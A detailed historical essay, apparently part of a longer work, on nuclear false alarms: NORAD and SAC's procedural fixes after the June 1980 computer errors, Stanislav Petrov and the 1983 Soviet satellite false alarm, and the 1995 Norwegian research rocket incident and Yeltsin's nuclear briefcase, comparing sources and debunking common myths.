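The most useful repairs would work whichever chip had failed. NORAD replaced the line test with an ordinary communications message that contained no missile counts, so a corrupted digit could no longer make it look like an attack warning. New software compared each outgoing message with the data used to produce it. NORAD also installed a display of what it was transmitting and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. The General Accounting Office blamed the June failures on insufficient software checks and considered them preventable.

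As a stopgap, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The switch left staff without some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail. NORAD's commander also began to release all outgoing warning messages himself. This put a person between the computer and the other command posts, but would also have added a step in a real attack.

SAC changed the instruction that had put its crews on alert. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer had been told to alert the bombers and tankers upon any indication of missile attack. Under the new instruction, he first had to compare data coming directly from the sensors with data from NORAD under most conditions. Budura's chronology describes a similar rule, under which SAC would not prepare its forces until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors had supplied direct data.

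On 13 June, Brown had defended the old practice of starting bomber engines in response to a warning. During the 1950s and early 1960s, SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 they waited on the ground, and Brown argued that their crews therefore had to react to every warning, however unlikely it looked afterwards. He added that starting engines was a far milder measure than the airborne patrols. The military was already revising its procedures when he wrote. *False Missile Alerts* (1980), the Pentagon report of 14 June, mentions interim warning procedures that the Joint Staff had to clarify by message on 12 June and that officers then discussed in a conference call.

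A SAC duty officer could compare the two sets of data in seconds because both were displayed in the same command post. On 3 June the check would have kept the engines off, since the sensors showed nothing. The rule offered less protection if the direct lines failed during an attack, which may be why it applied only under most conditions. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering any alert measures. NORAD had made several repairs at once, so the new rule was only partly responsible.

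### Did people correct the machine?

The officers had enough time to notice the error. In their Senate report, Hart and Goldwater wrote that the equipment had produced wrong information and that "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". They thought nobody could claim that the United States had come close to nuclear war. Brown advised Carter to tell the public that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Borning, who was much more worried about computers in nuclear command, agreed that the country had been nowhere near launching its missiles and thought most reviewers of the incidents shared this opinion. A much later article on the defence website Warrior Maven, citing the Senate report, calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated.

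Its strongest evidence is that no one convened a missile attack conference, so nobody asked the president for a decision. This establishes how close the United States came to a launch on those two days, but not how well the officers used their time.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, thinks the officers used the time badly. They could see from the satellites and radars that no attack was under way, but they kept taking a display of random numbers seriously. He sees no need for a conference of any kind on either day, and no reasonable explanation for the threat conference on 3 June. The checklists had no entry for a display that an officer did not trust, and nobody felt able to invent one. Podvig also criticises SAC for sounding its alarm on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing false messages, and for waiting 13 minutes after the Pentagon's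 conference closed to end the alert.

His criticism of the missile display conferences goes too far. Command posts routinely used them to discover disagreements between their displays, and on 6 June a conference revealed one in two minutes. SAC also had a plausible reason to wait. False numbers were still arriving ten minutes after the conference closed, and until they stopped, a duty officer could not easily have told a new warning from the fault. The crews had already received the order to shut down their engines, so waiting did little harm.

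The threat conference is a better example for Podvig's argument. NORAD had correctly concluded by minute 15 at the latest that there was no attack, but the procedure ran for another 17 minutes and led to an aircraft taking off. Podvig attributes this to the assumption behind the procedures, that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. Officers who train on that assumption will tend to finish a checklist even after the evidence points to a false alarm. In his view, keeping a person in the process guarantees little if that person's instructions leave no room to disbelieve the warning.

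Scott Sagan blames the organisations more than the officers on duty. In the National Security Archive's summary, he treats the alerts of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", failures to be expected occasionally in any sufficiently complex system. Officials who blamed a 46-cent chip, or a person with the wrong tape, could go on believing that the system itself was foolproof. But the faulty chip could produce false attack reports only because NORAD's line test used the format of an attack warning, nobody checked the outgoing messages, and NORAD could not see what it was sending.

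The handling of the president's command aircraft suggests that the organisations had learned something from November 1979. The aircraft took off then, but in June 1980 officers held it on the ground. The National Security Archive also takes it as a sign of learning that NORAD launched ten fighters in November and none in June. That comparison is less fair, because NORAD's own screens were clear in June and its officers had no reason to launch fighters.

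Sagan also argues that the same errors could have had worse results if, for instance, Soviet forces had been testing missiles at that moment or the two governments had been in a crisis. Borning shows how unrelated errors can look like a pattern. On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. A general reportedly feared that the reports together might set off NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a single massive nuclear attack.

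In June 1980, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were poor after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but there was no confrontation between their forces. Pentagon officials said they had seen no rise in Soviet readiness after the 3 June alert. When reporters asked whether a future false alarm might provoke such a rise, the Pentagon's spokesman, Thomas Ross, replied, "I'm going to duck that question." On 16 June the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought up the alerts with Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Cyrus Vance as secretary of state. Muskie told him that they posed no danger of war because human judgement stood in between.

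False alarms can also make a real attack easier to miss. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of erroneous data. They doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and wondered whether controllers were trained to strike the right balance between following a list and using their judgement. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent "the experience of repeated false alarms" from causing a real alarm to be ignored.

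SAC showed no sign of growing complacent that week, but the old rule required its officers to alert crews whatever they believed. They did so within about two minutes on 3 June and again on 6 June, when they already knew that the system was faulty. Under the new rule, a duty officer would have to decide whether his two displays agreed, and any scepticism he had developed after several false alarms could affect that decision.

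## 26 September 1983: Soviet satellites mistake sunlight for missile launches

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a command centre south-west of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. The warning came from a single satellite, well before any radar could have confirmed or contradicted it. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false, and journalists later called him the man who saved the world. After June 1980, by contrast, a SAC duty officer usually had to compare two sets of data before alerting any crews.

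The evidence is much thinner than for the American alerts. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent". Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence units, first described the alarm publicly in 1993. Most of the remaining evidence comes from interviews that Petrov gave years after the event, and his accounts varied.

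### A grazing view of the missile fields

The satellite belonged to Oko (Russian for "eye"), a system the Soviet military had formally accepted for service only in December 1982. Oko's sensors could not pick out a rocket plume against the Earth's surface, so its satellites viewed the American missile fields from the side. American warning satellites look down on the Earth from above the equator.

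Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that took it high above northern Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). From there, the missile fields in the United States were almost at the edge of the visible Earth, so a missile that had climbed a few miles would stand out against black space.

This view also helped protect against reflected sunlight. Carbon dioxide and water vapour in rocket exhaust glow strongly at certain infrared wavelengths, and the same gases in cold air absorb those wavelengths. Forden and colleagues believe the detectors had filters that let through only one such band. Sunlight reflected from a cloud or snowfield at the edge of the Earth crosses a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbs most of the light in that band.

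The same air also blocks the missile's light at first, so the satellite would not see a missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 or 30 to 40 kilometres, depending on the wavelength. The designers gave up seeing roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

They also planned to have several satellites watching at once, so that sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all. Each satellite could see the missile fields for about six hours a day, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). Four could cover a full day, but the design allowed for nine, one in each of nine evenly spaced orbital planes.

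According to Podvig's list of launches and failures, seven satellites were working in September 1983, in six of the nine orbital planes. Forden and colleagues identify the one that raised the alarm as Cosmos 1382, in the seventh plane; the sixth and eighth planes were empty. If the planes are numbered in order, satellites in neighbouring planes came into position about 2 hours 40 minutes apart, so Cosmos 1382 would have been the only satellite in position for more than four of its six hours. The alarm sounded when it was near the highest point of its orbit, which should fall within that period. A second satellite at a different angle would probably not have caught the same reflection.

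### How the sunlight got through

Forden and colleagues reconstructed the positions of the satellite, the sun and the missile fields that night. By their account, a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have met the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox this alignment could make a cloud act as a mirror and send many times more light towards the satellite. High clouds also had much less air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer counted one launch after another.

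The equinox had been three days earlier, in the first autumn after the system's formal acceptance. Geoffrey Forden suggests in his account for PBS that this alignment may not have occurred before while the system was operational.

The Soviet part of this explanation comes from Votintsev, who reported that an investigating commission had found that the software mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The outside analysts inferred the high clouds, the mirror effect and the role of the equinox, and they call the clouds over Malmstrom a "guess".

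They found some support in what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it put a warning satellite in an orbit that kept it over one point on the equator, above the Atlantic, where it saw the same missile fields from a different angle. The support is modest because Podvig's list includes an attempt to use that kind of orbit in 1975, before the false alarm. One semi-official Russian history also dates the alarm to July 1983, which would rule out the equinox as an explanation. In a post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig says this date may be an error.

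### What Petrov saw and whom he called

Petrov was a 44-year-old military engineer who had written the post's emergency protocol. In a 2004 interview printed in the Sun Journal, he described a control room with about 120 people, a red light flashing the word START, and a message announcing a missile attack. The computer reported five Minuteman missiles. His staff jumped up and looked at him, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

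The system gave its warning the highest reliability rating. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, that rating made Petrov suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach it in those conditions. His crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. Other operators watching pictures directly from the satellite's sensors could not confirm a launch.

Petrov then phoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. He told the news agency TASS that he had called after two minutes. A note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), which draws on his interview with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, puts his decision at less than five minutes after the alert began. In 2004 he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure that the alarm was false, and the Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make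 some kind of decision*, published 32 years after the alarm, quotes him as saying that he was "only 50/50".

His main reason was the number of missiles. He had been taught that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he thought nobody would start a war with five. Relations with Washington were terrible, but he believed only someone completely mad would launch such an attack.

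He also distrusted the system. He had spent several weeks debugging its main computer, and only seven of Oko's first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, had worked for more than 100 days. The satellites were designed to destroy themselves if ground controllers lost contact with them, and 11 of the first 31 had done so.

Chatham House also lists the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false, but this could hardly have helped him when he decided. According to Forden and colleagues, Soviet ground radars might have given 15 minutes' warning, so missiles from Montana would have stayed below the radars' horizon for about the first 15 minutes of flight. Two to five minutes after the alarm, when Petrov made his decision, the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real.

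Over the next 15 minutes, the radars became able to show whether missiles were coming. Petrov remembered that time as a terrifying wait for the missiles to hit. They would have taken about half an hour to arrive, though, so 15 minutes is closer to when radars would have detected them. Podvig's list of Petrov's reasons does not mention the radars.

### How the story changed in retelling

In the 2004 interview, Petrov says that he called and reported a false alarm. The alert itself had probably gone up the chain of command automatically by then, so he could not have kept it secret. The most common error in accounts of the incident is that he kept the warning to himself. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to report it to his superiors. PBS says he refused to pass the alert on, and a 2022 *Miami Herald* story in the National Security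 Archive's collection repeats the claim. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action".

Some details have become more dramatic in later accounts. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the word "LAUNCH" on the screen was an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. Russian uses the word *start* for a rocket launch, so the display almost certainly meant that a missile had been launched. Chatham House writes that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and their readings matched the first warning. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig's list, which indicates that Cosmos 1382 probably had no companion satellite at that hour.

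Petrov's own accounts also differ. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Moscow think tank, points out that he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the screen operators' reports, and in others that their failure to see a launch helped him decide. He also described a disconnected red button at his post, but Vasily Lata, a retired general, told the think tank there had never been one.

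Lata also said that Oko was still in trial operation and outside the decision-making loop, but the system had been formally accepted nine months earlier. PIR Center itself adds that Petrov's duty was to report alarms while a higher centre analysed them, but Forden and colleagues write that Petrov's centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings before forwarding them. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account of the night. The inconsistencies are mostly in the details, and the sceptics do not dispute that the alarm happened or that Petrov called it false.

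Accounts of the aftermath also conflict. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, Petrov's superiors questioned him, praised him and promised him a reward, then reprimanded him over paperwork. He had not filled in his log book during the alarm because, he said, he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. Petrov denied that anyone had persecuted him, and left the military in 1984. PIR Center writes that he was discharged for disclosing the incident without permission, but it gives no source, and the story did not become public until 1993. Petrov thought that decorating him would have meant blaming the system's eminent designers.

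### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

Podvig argues that Petrov was probably not the only safeguard against the false alarm. Petrov's centre, Serpukhov-15, reported to the command post of the early-warning army. Above that were the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, which would have had to contact the political leaders. The alarm appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, as other alarms did fairly regularly, and Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. Officers at three higher levels could therefore have rejected the warning without him.

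Podvig also considers what Soviet leaders would have done if nobody had rejected the alarm. In the late 1960s, a government commission settled a dispute between rival missile designers by recommending that the Soviet Union ride out an attack before retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and could not detect an attack early enough for a true launch on warning.

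In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began moving to a posture that Podvig calls launch from under attack, in which missiles that survived the first explosions could be fired while other warheads were still arriving. He argues that under both this posture and the earlier one, Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

The Soviets kept their launch system physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. To connect the system, the leaders had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, probably after a conference call between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. This command also gave a reserve command post authority to retaliate, for example through the Perimeter system of command rockets, if explosions had occurred and the leadership was lost. Podvig thinks a preliminary command would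 have been the most serious result if everyone above Petrov had believed the alarm.

Two earlier false alarms had not led anyone to begin the retaliation procedure. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was demonstrating the system to a senior party official and ran a training programme on the combat computer without telling his superiors. This sent an alarm about a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979, a computer treated the track of an American missile used for calibration as real.

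An earlier malfunction suggests that Soviet officers were willing to disbelieve their equipment. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent a combat alert order to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed it.

In his post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig calls it "certain" that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, but in his 2025 paper he calls it "likely". He concedes that the Soviet system technically allowed launch on warning, and that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or said nothing.

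Bruce Blair, the former launch officer and critic of the American posture, held that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have ordered retaliation. *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (Blair, 1993) argues that both superpowers had come to depend on launch on warning because their command systems were so vulnerable. Blair (2014) later called stable deterrence based on riding out an attack a Cold War "fiction", because either side could easily kill the other's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Leaders who fear this have a strong reason to launch before the first explosion, even if their procedures require them to wait.

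The mood of 1983 lends this some support. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its autumn exercises as cover for a first strike. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that ground controllers took for an American spy plane, killing 269 people. Soviet commanders could evidently act on a mistaken identification, though firing on one aircraft required a much simpler sequence of commands than a nuclear launch.

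The effect of the leadership's condition is harder to judge. General Secretary Yuri Andropov was seriously ill, and The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* mentions doubts about whether such a leadership could respond in time to a real attack. A launch within minutes because of five blips seems less likely under those conditions. The same article notes that American Pershing II missiles could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, but they were not yet in Europe in September.

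Blair's argument also has weaknesses as evidence about this night. The secret studies he discusses in 2014 concerned a Soviet attack on American leaders, and he thought the Soviet Union generally controlled its weapons more tightly than the United States did. Podvig adds that Soviet forces had backup command posts and were built to retaliate after heavy losses. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

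Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated against an American attack. Podvig would agree, and the dispute is over whether Soviet leaders would have launched before any American warhead exploded.

Several kinds of record could settle it:

- The General Staff's log for the night would show whether anyone contacted Andropov or prepared a preliminary command.
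- The standing orders in force that September would show whether a launch required confirmed explosions.
- Records of exercises would show whether commanders practised launching earlier than the orders allowed.
- The commission's full report might include how quickly the higher centres dismissed the alarm.

Podvig cites none of these and relies mainly on interviews and memoirs by people who knew the system. His case is still stronger, because he can describe the steps between an alarm and a launch, whereas Blair has to assume that frightened leaders would have skipped some of them. Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, although he could not have known that when he picked up the telephone.

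### What Petrov added

Any officer at the General Staff could have noticed that five missiles made a strange first strike. But the small number did not prove that the alarm was false. If Blair was right that a few weapons could wipe out a country's leadership, a small salvo might have been the start of such an attack.

Petrov's doubts about the sensor were harder to replace. The higher centres received an alarm that a computer had classified as an attack. Petrov knew the computer's faults, found its confidence rating implausible, and could ask the people in his own control room what they saw. His telephone call passed on information that the automatic message left out.

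Petrov also had to be willing to contradict the computer. The system's designers took pride in having a computer, rather than a person, assess the data. According to the *Miami Herald*, Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have said a word against him if he had reported an attack. Confirming the alarm was safer for his career than denying it, which would have made him responsible if the missiles were real. Blair, who met him, thought he had not been conditioned to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final. Chatham House reports that Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Another officer might have made the same decision, but there is no way to test this.

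### How much depended on time

Petrov told Hoffman that he and his staff spent the first 15 seconds in shock. In the next few minutes, he had time to order the equipment checks and ask the operators what they could see. The delay also allowed time for the count to grow. A single launch might be the start of a large salvo, but the count stopped at five, and many more missiles should have appeared within a few minutes if hundreds had been on their way.

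The table sets Petrov's decision against what Soviet officers would have learned during a real attack from Montana.

| Minutes after launch | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The satellite detects the plumes |
| About 7 at the latest | The point by which Petrov had judged the alarm false |
| About 15 | Ground radars begin to detect the missiles |
| About 30 | Warheads explode |

The Soviet Union had built the Oko satellites to extend its warning from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Oko produced the false alarm, but early enough for the radars to contradict it. Anyone who could wait 15 minutes could have checked the alarm against radar, the second kind of sensor that dual phenomenology requires, without relying on Petrov's judgment.

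Petrov believed that the leaders had much less time, about 12 minutes to wake up, reach their telephones, understand his report and decide on a counterattack. Other accounts give figures between 8 and 15 minutes. According to Russia Matters, Petrov himself had ten minutes. All these figures assume that the leaders would want to fire before the warheads landed. If Podvig is right, they would not have faced that deadline.

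In his account for PBS, Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have mistakenly fired its missiles if the sunlight had produced hundreds of reported launches. Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubt, and the attack would have looked more convincing with each minute he spent at his console. The radars would still have shown nothing a quarter of an hour after the supposed launch, but this would have helped only if leaders were prepared to wait that long.

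## 25 January 1995: a Norwegian research rocket sets off a Russian alert

Shortly before sunrise on 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists working with NASA launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian warning radars detected it and apparently raised an alarm. Unlike the missiles a satellite had falsely detected in 1983, this rocket was real and the sensors had worked, so the officers on duty had to decide what it was. American officers had faced a similar question for five minutes in March 1980, when a Soviet training missile might have been heading for Oregon.

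The rocket and Norway's advance notice are well documented, but the Russian response is not. Forden and colleagues note that Moscow never released official details. The most famous part of the story, that President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase, comes from Yeltsin himself.

### Why the rocket looked like a Trident

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, with four stages that each burn their fuel and drop away. Nine days after the launch, Higgins reported in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, in the London newspaper *The Independent*, that the rocket was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons. The range had fired 606 research rockets before it without trouble, but this was one of the largest.

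Russian officers worried most about the Trident, an American missile with several warheads, because submarines carried it in nearby waters. A Trident II weighs nearly ten times as much as a Black Brant, although the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) describes the Black Brant as roughly the size of a Trident II. The two moved similarly, and motion was most of what a low-resolution radar could measure.

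A radar cannot detect a rocket until it climbs above the horizon. Forden and colleagues compared the Black Brant's flight with a Trident's and worked out what the Russian radars would have picked up:

- The first two stages fell away so low that the radars never detected them.
- The third stage burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried the empty casing up into view. It trailed the rocket at about the speed and distance at which a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile.
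- The fourth stage, still burning, matched the speed and altitude of a Trident powered by its second stage.
- The rocket threw off its nosecone at about the height and speed at which a Trident does.

The horizon therefore hid the two extra stages, which would have been the easiest way to tell the rockets apart. Forden and colleagues call it a "near certainty" that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this sequence. They inferred this from the physics, without access to the Russian software.

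The rocket may also have looked like several missiles. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) write in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that its separating stages gave that impression.

Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning system, later said that civilian and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight. He said that on a different trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, so a rocket with that range could have reached it.

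### Why one missile could look like the start of an attack

The alert involved a single rocket flying north, away from Russia. Stanislav Petrov had dismissed the 1983 alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles, and his reasoning should apply even more strongly to one.

Forden and colleagues note that nuclear explosions at high altitude can blind a radar, and that the Black Brant's path crossed the route that missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A Trident on that path could have set off several warheads between the Russian radars and the missiles they were supposed to detect. After that, the radars could not have shown how many land-based missiles were coming, or whether other Tridents were on their way from the North Atlantic.

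Officers could rule out a strike on Moscow once the radar track showed that the missile would land elsewhere. They could not rule out an attempt to blind the radars, because a missile used for that would not have been heading for Moscow.

It is uncertain whether anyone in Russia had the blinding scenario in mind that morning. Russian military newspapers described it in 2014, long after American analysts had published it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says only that fear of an electromagnetic pulse from a lone missile "might have been" one reason why the duty general passed the alert upwards. A warning officer quoted by the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 recalled that his unit did not need to do anything extraordinary because the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, in Norway's Arctic archipelago of Svalbard.

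Fear of blame may also have led the radar crew to report the rocket. Nikolay Devyanin, a specialist on the warning system, said that the duty officers did not want to become scapegoats, as others had after a German teenager flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed by Red Square. They did what their instructions and drills prescribed. Reporting the rocket was reversible and left the decision to people with more information.

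### Ten minutes of tracking

Launch and landing times are firm, but the times of the Russian decisions are second-hand.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rocket leaves Andøya at 06:24 GMT |
| First few | It rises above the radar horizon, and the warning system raises an alarm |
| About 8 | Senior officers conclude that it is heading out to sea, according to Blair and colleagues |
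| About 10 to 12 | The rocket nears its highest point, and Russia ends the alert, according to Forden and colleagues |
| 23 | The last stage falls into the sea |

Forden and colleagues repeat a report that Russia tracked the rocket for roughly ten minutes. This fits the 23-minute flight, since the rocket should have reached its highest point, about 1,500 kilometres up, after 11 or 12 minutes. Yeltsin, however, boasted that his forces had known within a minute where the rocket would come down, and a Russian government newspaper reported in 2020 that the crisis had lasted about half an hour.

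Ten minutes would have been a long time to wait in a real attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it. Most of the Russian missile fields would have come under attack within minutes of that.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, thought that Russian procedures reflected this short flight time. In an interview for the American television series *Frontline*, he said that command posts had ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide whether to retaliate. He said confusion may have lasted for eight of those minutes. In his article with Feiveson and von Hippel, he allowed just under 15 minutes for the whole process, including a few minutes to send the launch order.

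However, the estimate for Moscow applies to other missiles, which would have had to be following the Black Brant. Unless something had blinded the radars, they could have detected missiles coming from the Atlantic, so each minute without a second group of tracks or an explosion made an attack from that direction less likely. Waiting could not rule out an attack from the Pacific, where Russia had neither radar nor satellite coverage. Tridents launched from there could have hit Moscow without warning.

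### What the satellites could and could not see

The best evidence against an attack probably came from Oko, a network in which one satellite had mistaken sunlight for missiles in 1983. All nine of its orbital positions were filled in January 1995, and Russia also had several warning satellites in fixed positions above the equator. The satellites were watching the American land-based missile fields and had detected no launches.

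If the rocket had been meant to hide an attack by land-based missiles, those missiles would have had to be in the air soon, and the satellites would have detected them well before the radars could. Forden and colleagues conclude that a blinding strike with no attack following it "would have puzzled even the coldest Cold Warrior". The argument is convincing, but it is the analysts' reconstruction, and they cite no Russian officer who said that the satellites had settled the question.

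The satellites had a narrow view of the missile fields and could not see most of the waters from which a submarine might fire. They could neither identify the Norwegian rocket nor rule out a larger attack by Tridents, so Russia could not apply dual phenomenology to the rocket itself. Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, boasted that three tracking stations had followed it. Additional radars could help establish the rocket's path, but a second radar with the same limits might also have mistaken it for a Trident.

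Forden and colleagues warned in 2000 that a similar incident would have become more dangerous. Most of the satellites had failed or drifted out of position, and the network could cover the missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. Pavel Podvig, one of those colleagues, later argued against repairs. In a 2005 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he wrote that restoring the system would make an accidental launch more likely, and summed up his position as "no system - no problem". Leaders without a warning system cannot launch on a false warning from it. In 1995, however, radars alone raised the alarm and the satellites supplied a reason to doubt it, so losing only the satellites would have removed that reason while leaving the alarm in place.

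### The notice Norway had sent

On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to all the embassies in Oslo to announce that three research rockets would be launched between 15 January and 10 February. The letter, which the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) has published in full, named one of them as a Black Brant XII, "a four stage configuration". It gave a daily launch window from 5 a.m. to noon and the areas where each stage might fall, but no exact dates, because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions.

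The letter also told the embassies that no reply was necessary, so Norway could not have learned from a missing reply that the message had gone astray. Its main purpose was to keep ships out of the way. It did not say how high the rocket would climb or that the rocket was much larger than earlier ones.

Norway gave further warnings through the international network for air traffic notices and, on the day of the launch, by radio to ships and regional air traffic controllers. A Russian scientist was visiting the range when the rocket went up.

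According to the museum, the notice never reached Russian officials. But within days of the launch, Yury Fokin, a diplomat at the Russian foreign ministry, said that his ministry had passed it to the defence ministry on 28 December and again on 30 December (*Ministry Warned, Twice*, The Moscow Times). Fokin was trying to clear his own ministry of blame, but he gave specific dates, and the defence ministry declined to comment. If he was right, the notice got lost somewhere between the defence ministry and the officers watching the radars.

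Podvig thinks it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps the warning command centre, never received the launch notice. He had earlier suggested that somebody might have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket would be unusually large. The operators would then have expected another small research rocket and not recognised the one that appeared.

If a notice had reached the operators, they could have checked the track against a harmless explanation and saved most of the ten minutes. Some doubt would have remained, because an attacker could announce a research flight as cover. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket in January 1999, and a spokesman for the missile forces announced matter-of-factly that it posed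 no threat.

### What is known about Yeltsin's briefcase

The public learned about the rocket that afternoon, hours after it had fallen into the sea, when the Russian news agency Interfax falsely reported that air defences had shot down a missile. Interfax withdrew the story within about an hour and blamed a senior military source. Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have shot one down. The report briefly unsettled currency markets, and the head of the Norwegian range learned of it when a bank telephoned to ask whether he was responsible for a jump in the dollar.

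Yeltsin spoke to Interfax the next day, during a trip to the city of Lipetsk. *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, in The Moscow Times, quotes him as saying that he had "yesterday used for the first time my 'black' suitcase with the button" and had followed the rocket with his generals "from beginning to end". The article notes that it was unclear whether he meant the nuclear briefcase.

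The device, called Cheget, is a communications terminal. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one. It connects them to a conference call, displays warning information and lets them authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Blair explained that the president's code does not launch anything by itself, because the General Staff has to turn it into an order to the missile crews. Opening the briefcase would have been a serious step, but it would only have started a consultation.

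Later writers generally accepted Yeltsin's account. Blair and colleagues described him holding the briefcase and hurriedly conferring with his advisers, and a 1998 *Washington Post* article reported that the alert had gone off on all three devices. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gave a milder version in 1997, writing that the system had automatically activated everyone up to Yeltsin but that the alert had reportedly not reached the launch teams. Sokov had left the foreign ministry in 1992, so his account was second-hand.

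There were doubts about Yeltsin's account from the start. Higgins found Western military observers in Moscow who thought that Yeltsin might have invented the whole episode. Yeltsin also said that the rocket was small and that Norway had not expected Russia to notice it, but it was among the largest ever fired from Andøya and carried transmitters that made it easy to follow. His claim that the military had understood everything within a minute is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he spent several minutes wondering whether to retaliate.

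Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate. His army was fighting a badly prepared war in Chechnya, and he used the rocket to praise the army's competence. The newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that week that he had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, adds that the services in charge of the warning system were resisting a takeover by the missile forces and wanted to look useful.

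Podvig's 2025 paper offers the strongest evidence against the claim that Yeltsin used his briefcase during the alert. Podvig writes that no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January, and that there is some evidence that officials demonstrated Yeltsin's to him the next day. The evidence for the demonstration is a message that Podvig received in 2014 from Blair, who had done more than almost anyone to spread the dramatic version of the story. Podvig does not reproduce the message, so it is hard to tell how Blair knew. Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase while the rocket was in the air, but only Russian records could settle the question.

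### The most dangerous moment, or three out of ten?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" in a 1999 book. He argued that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to a threat that seemed real, when an immediate decision to launch was possible. His main reason for the claim would be wrong if Yeltsin first opened his briefcase the next day.

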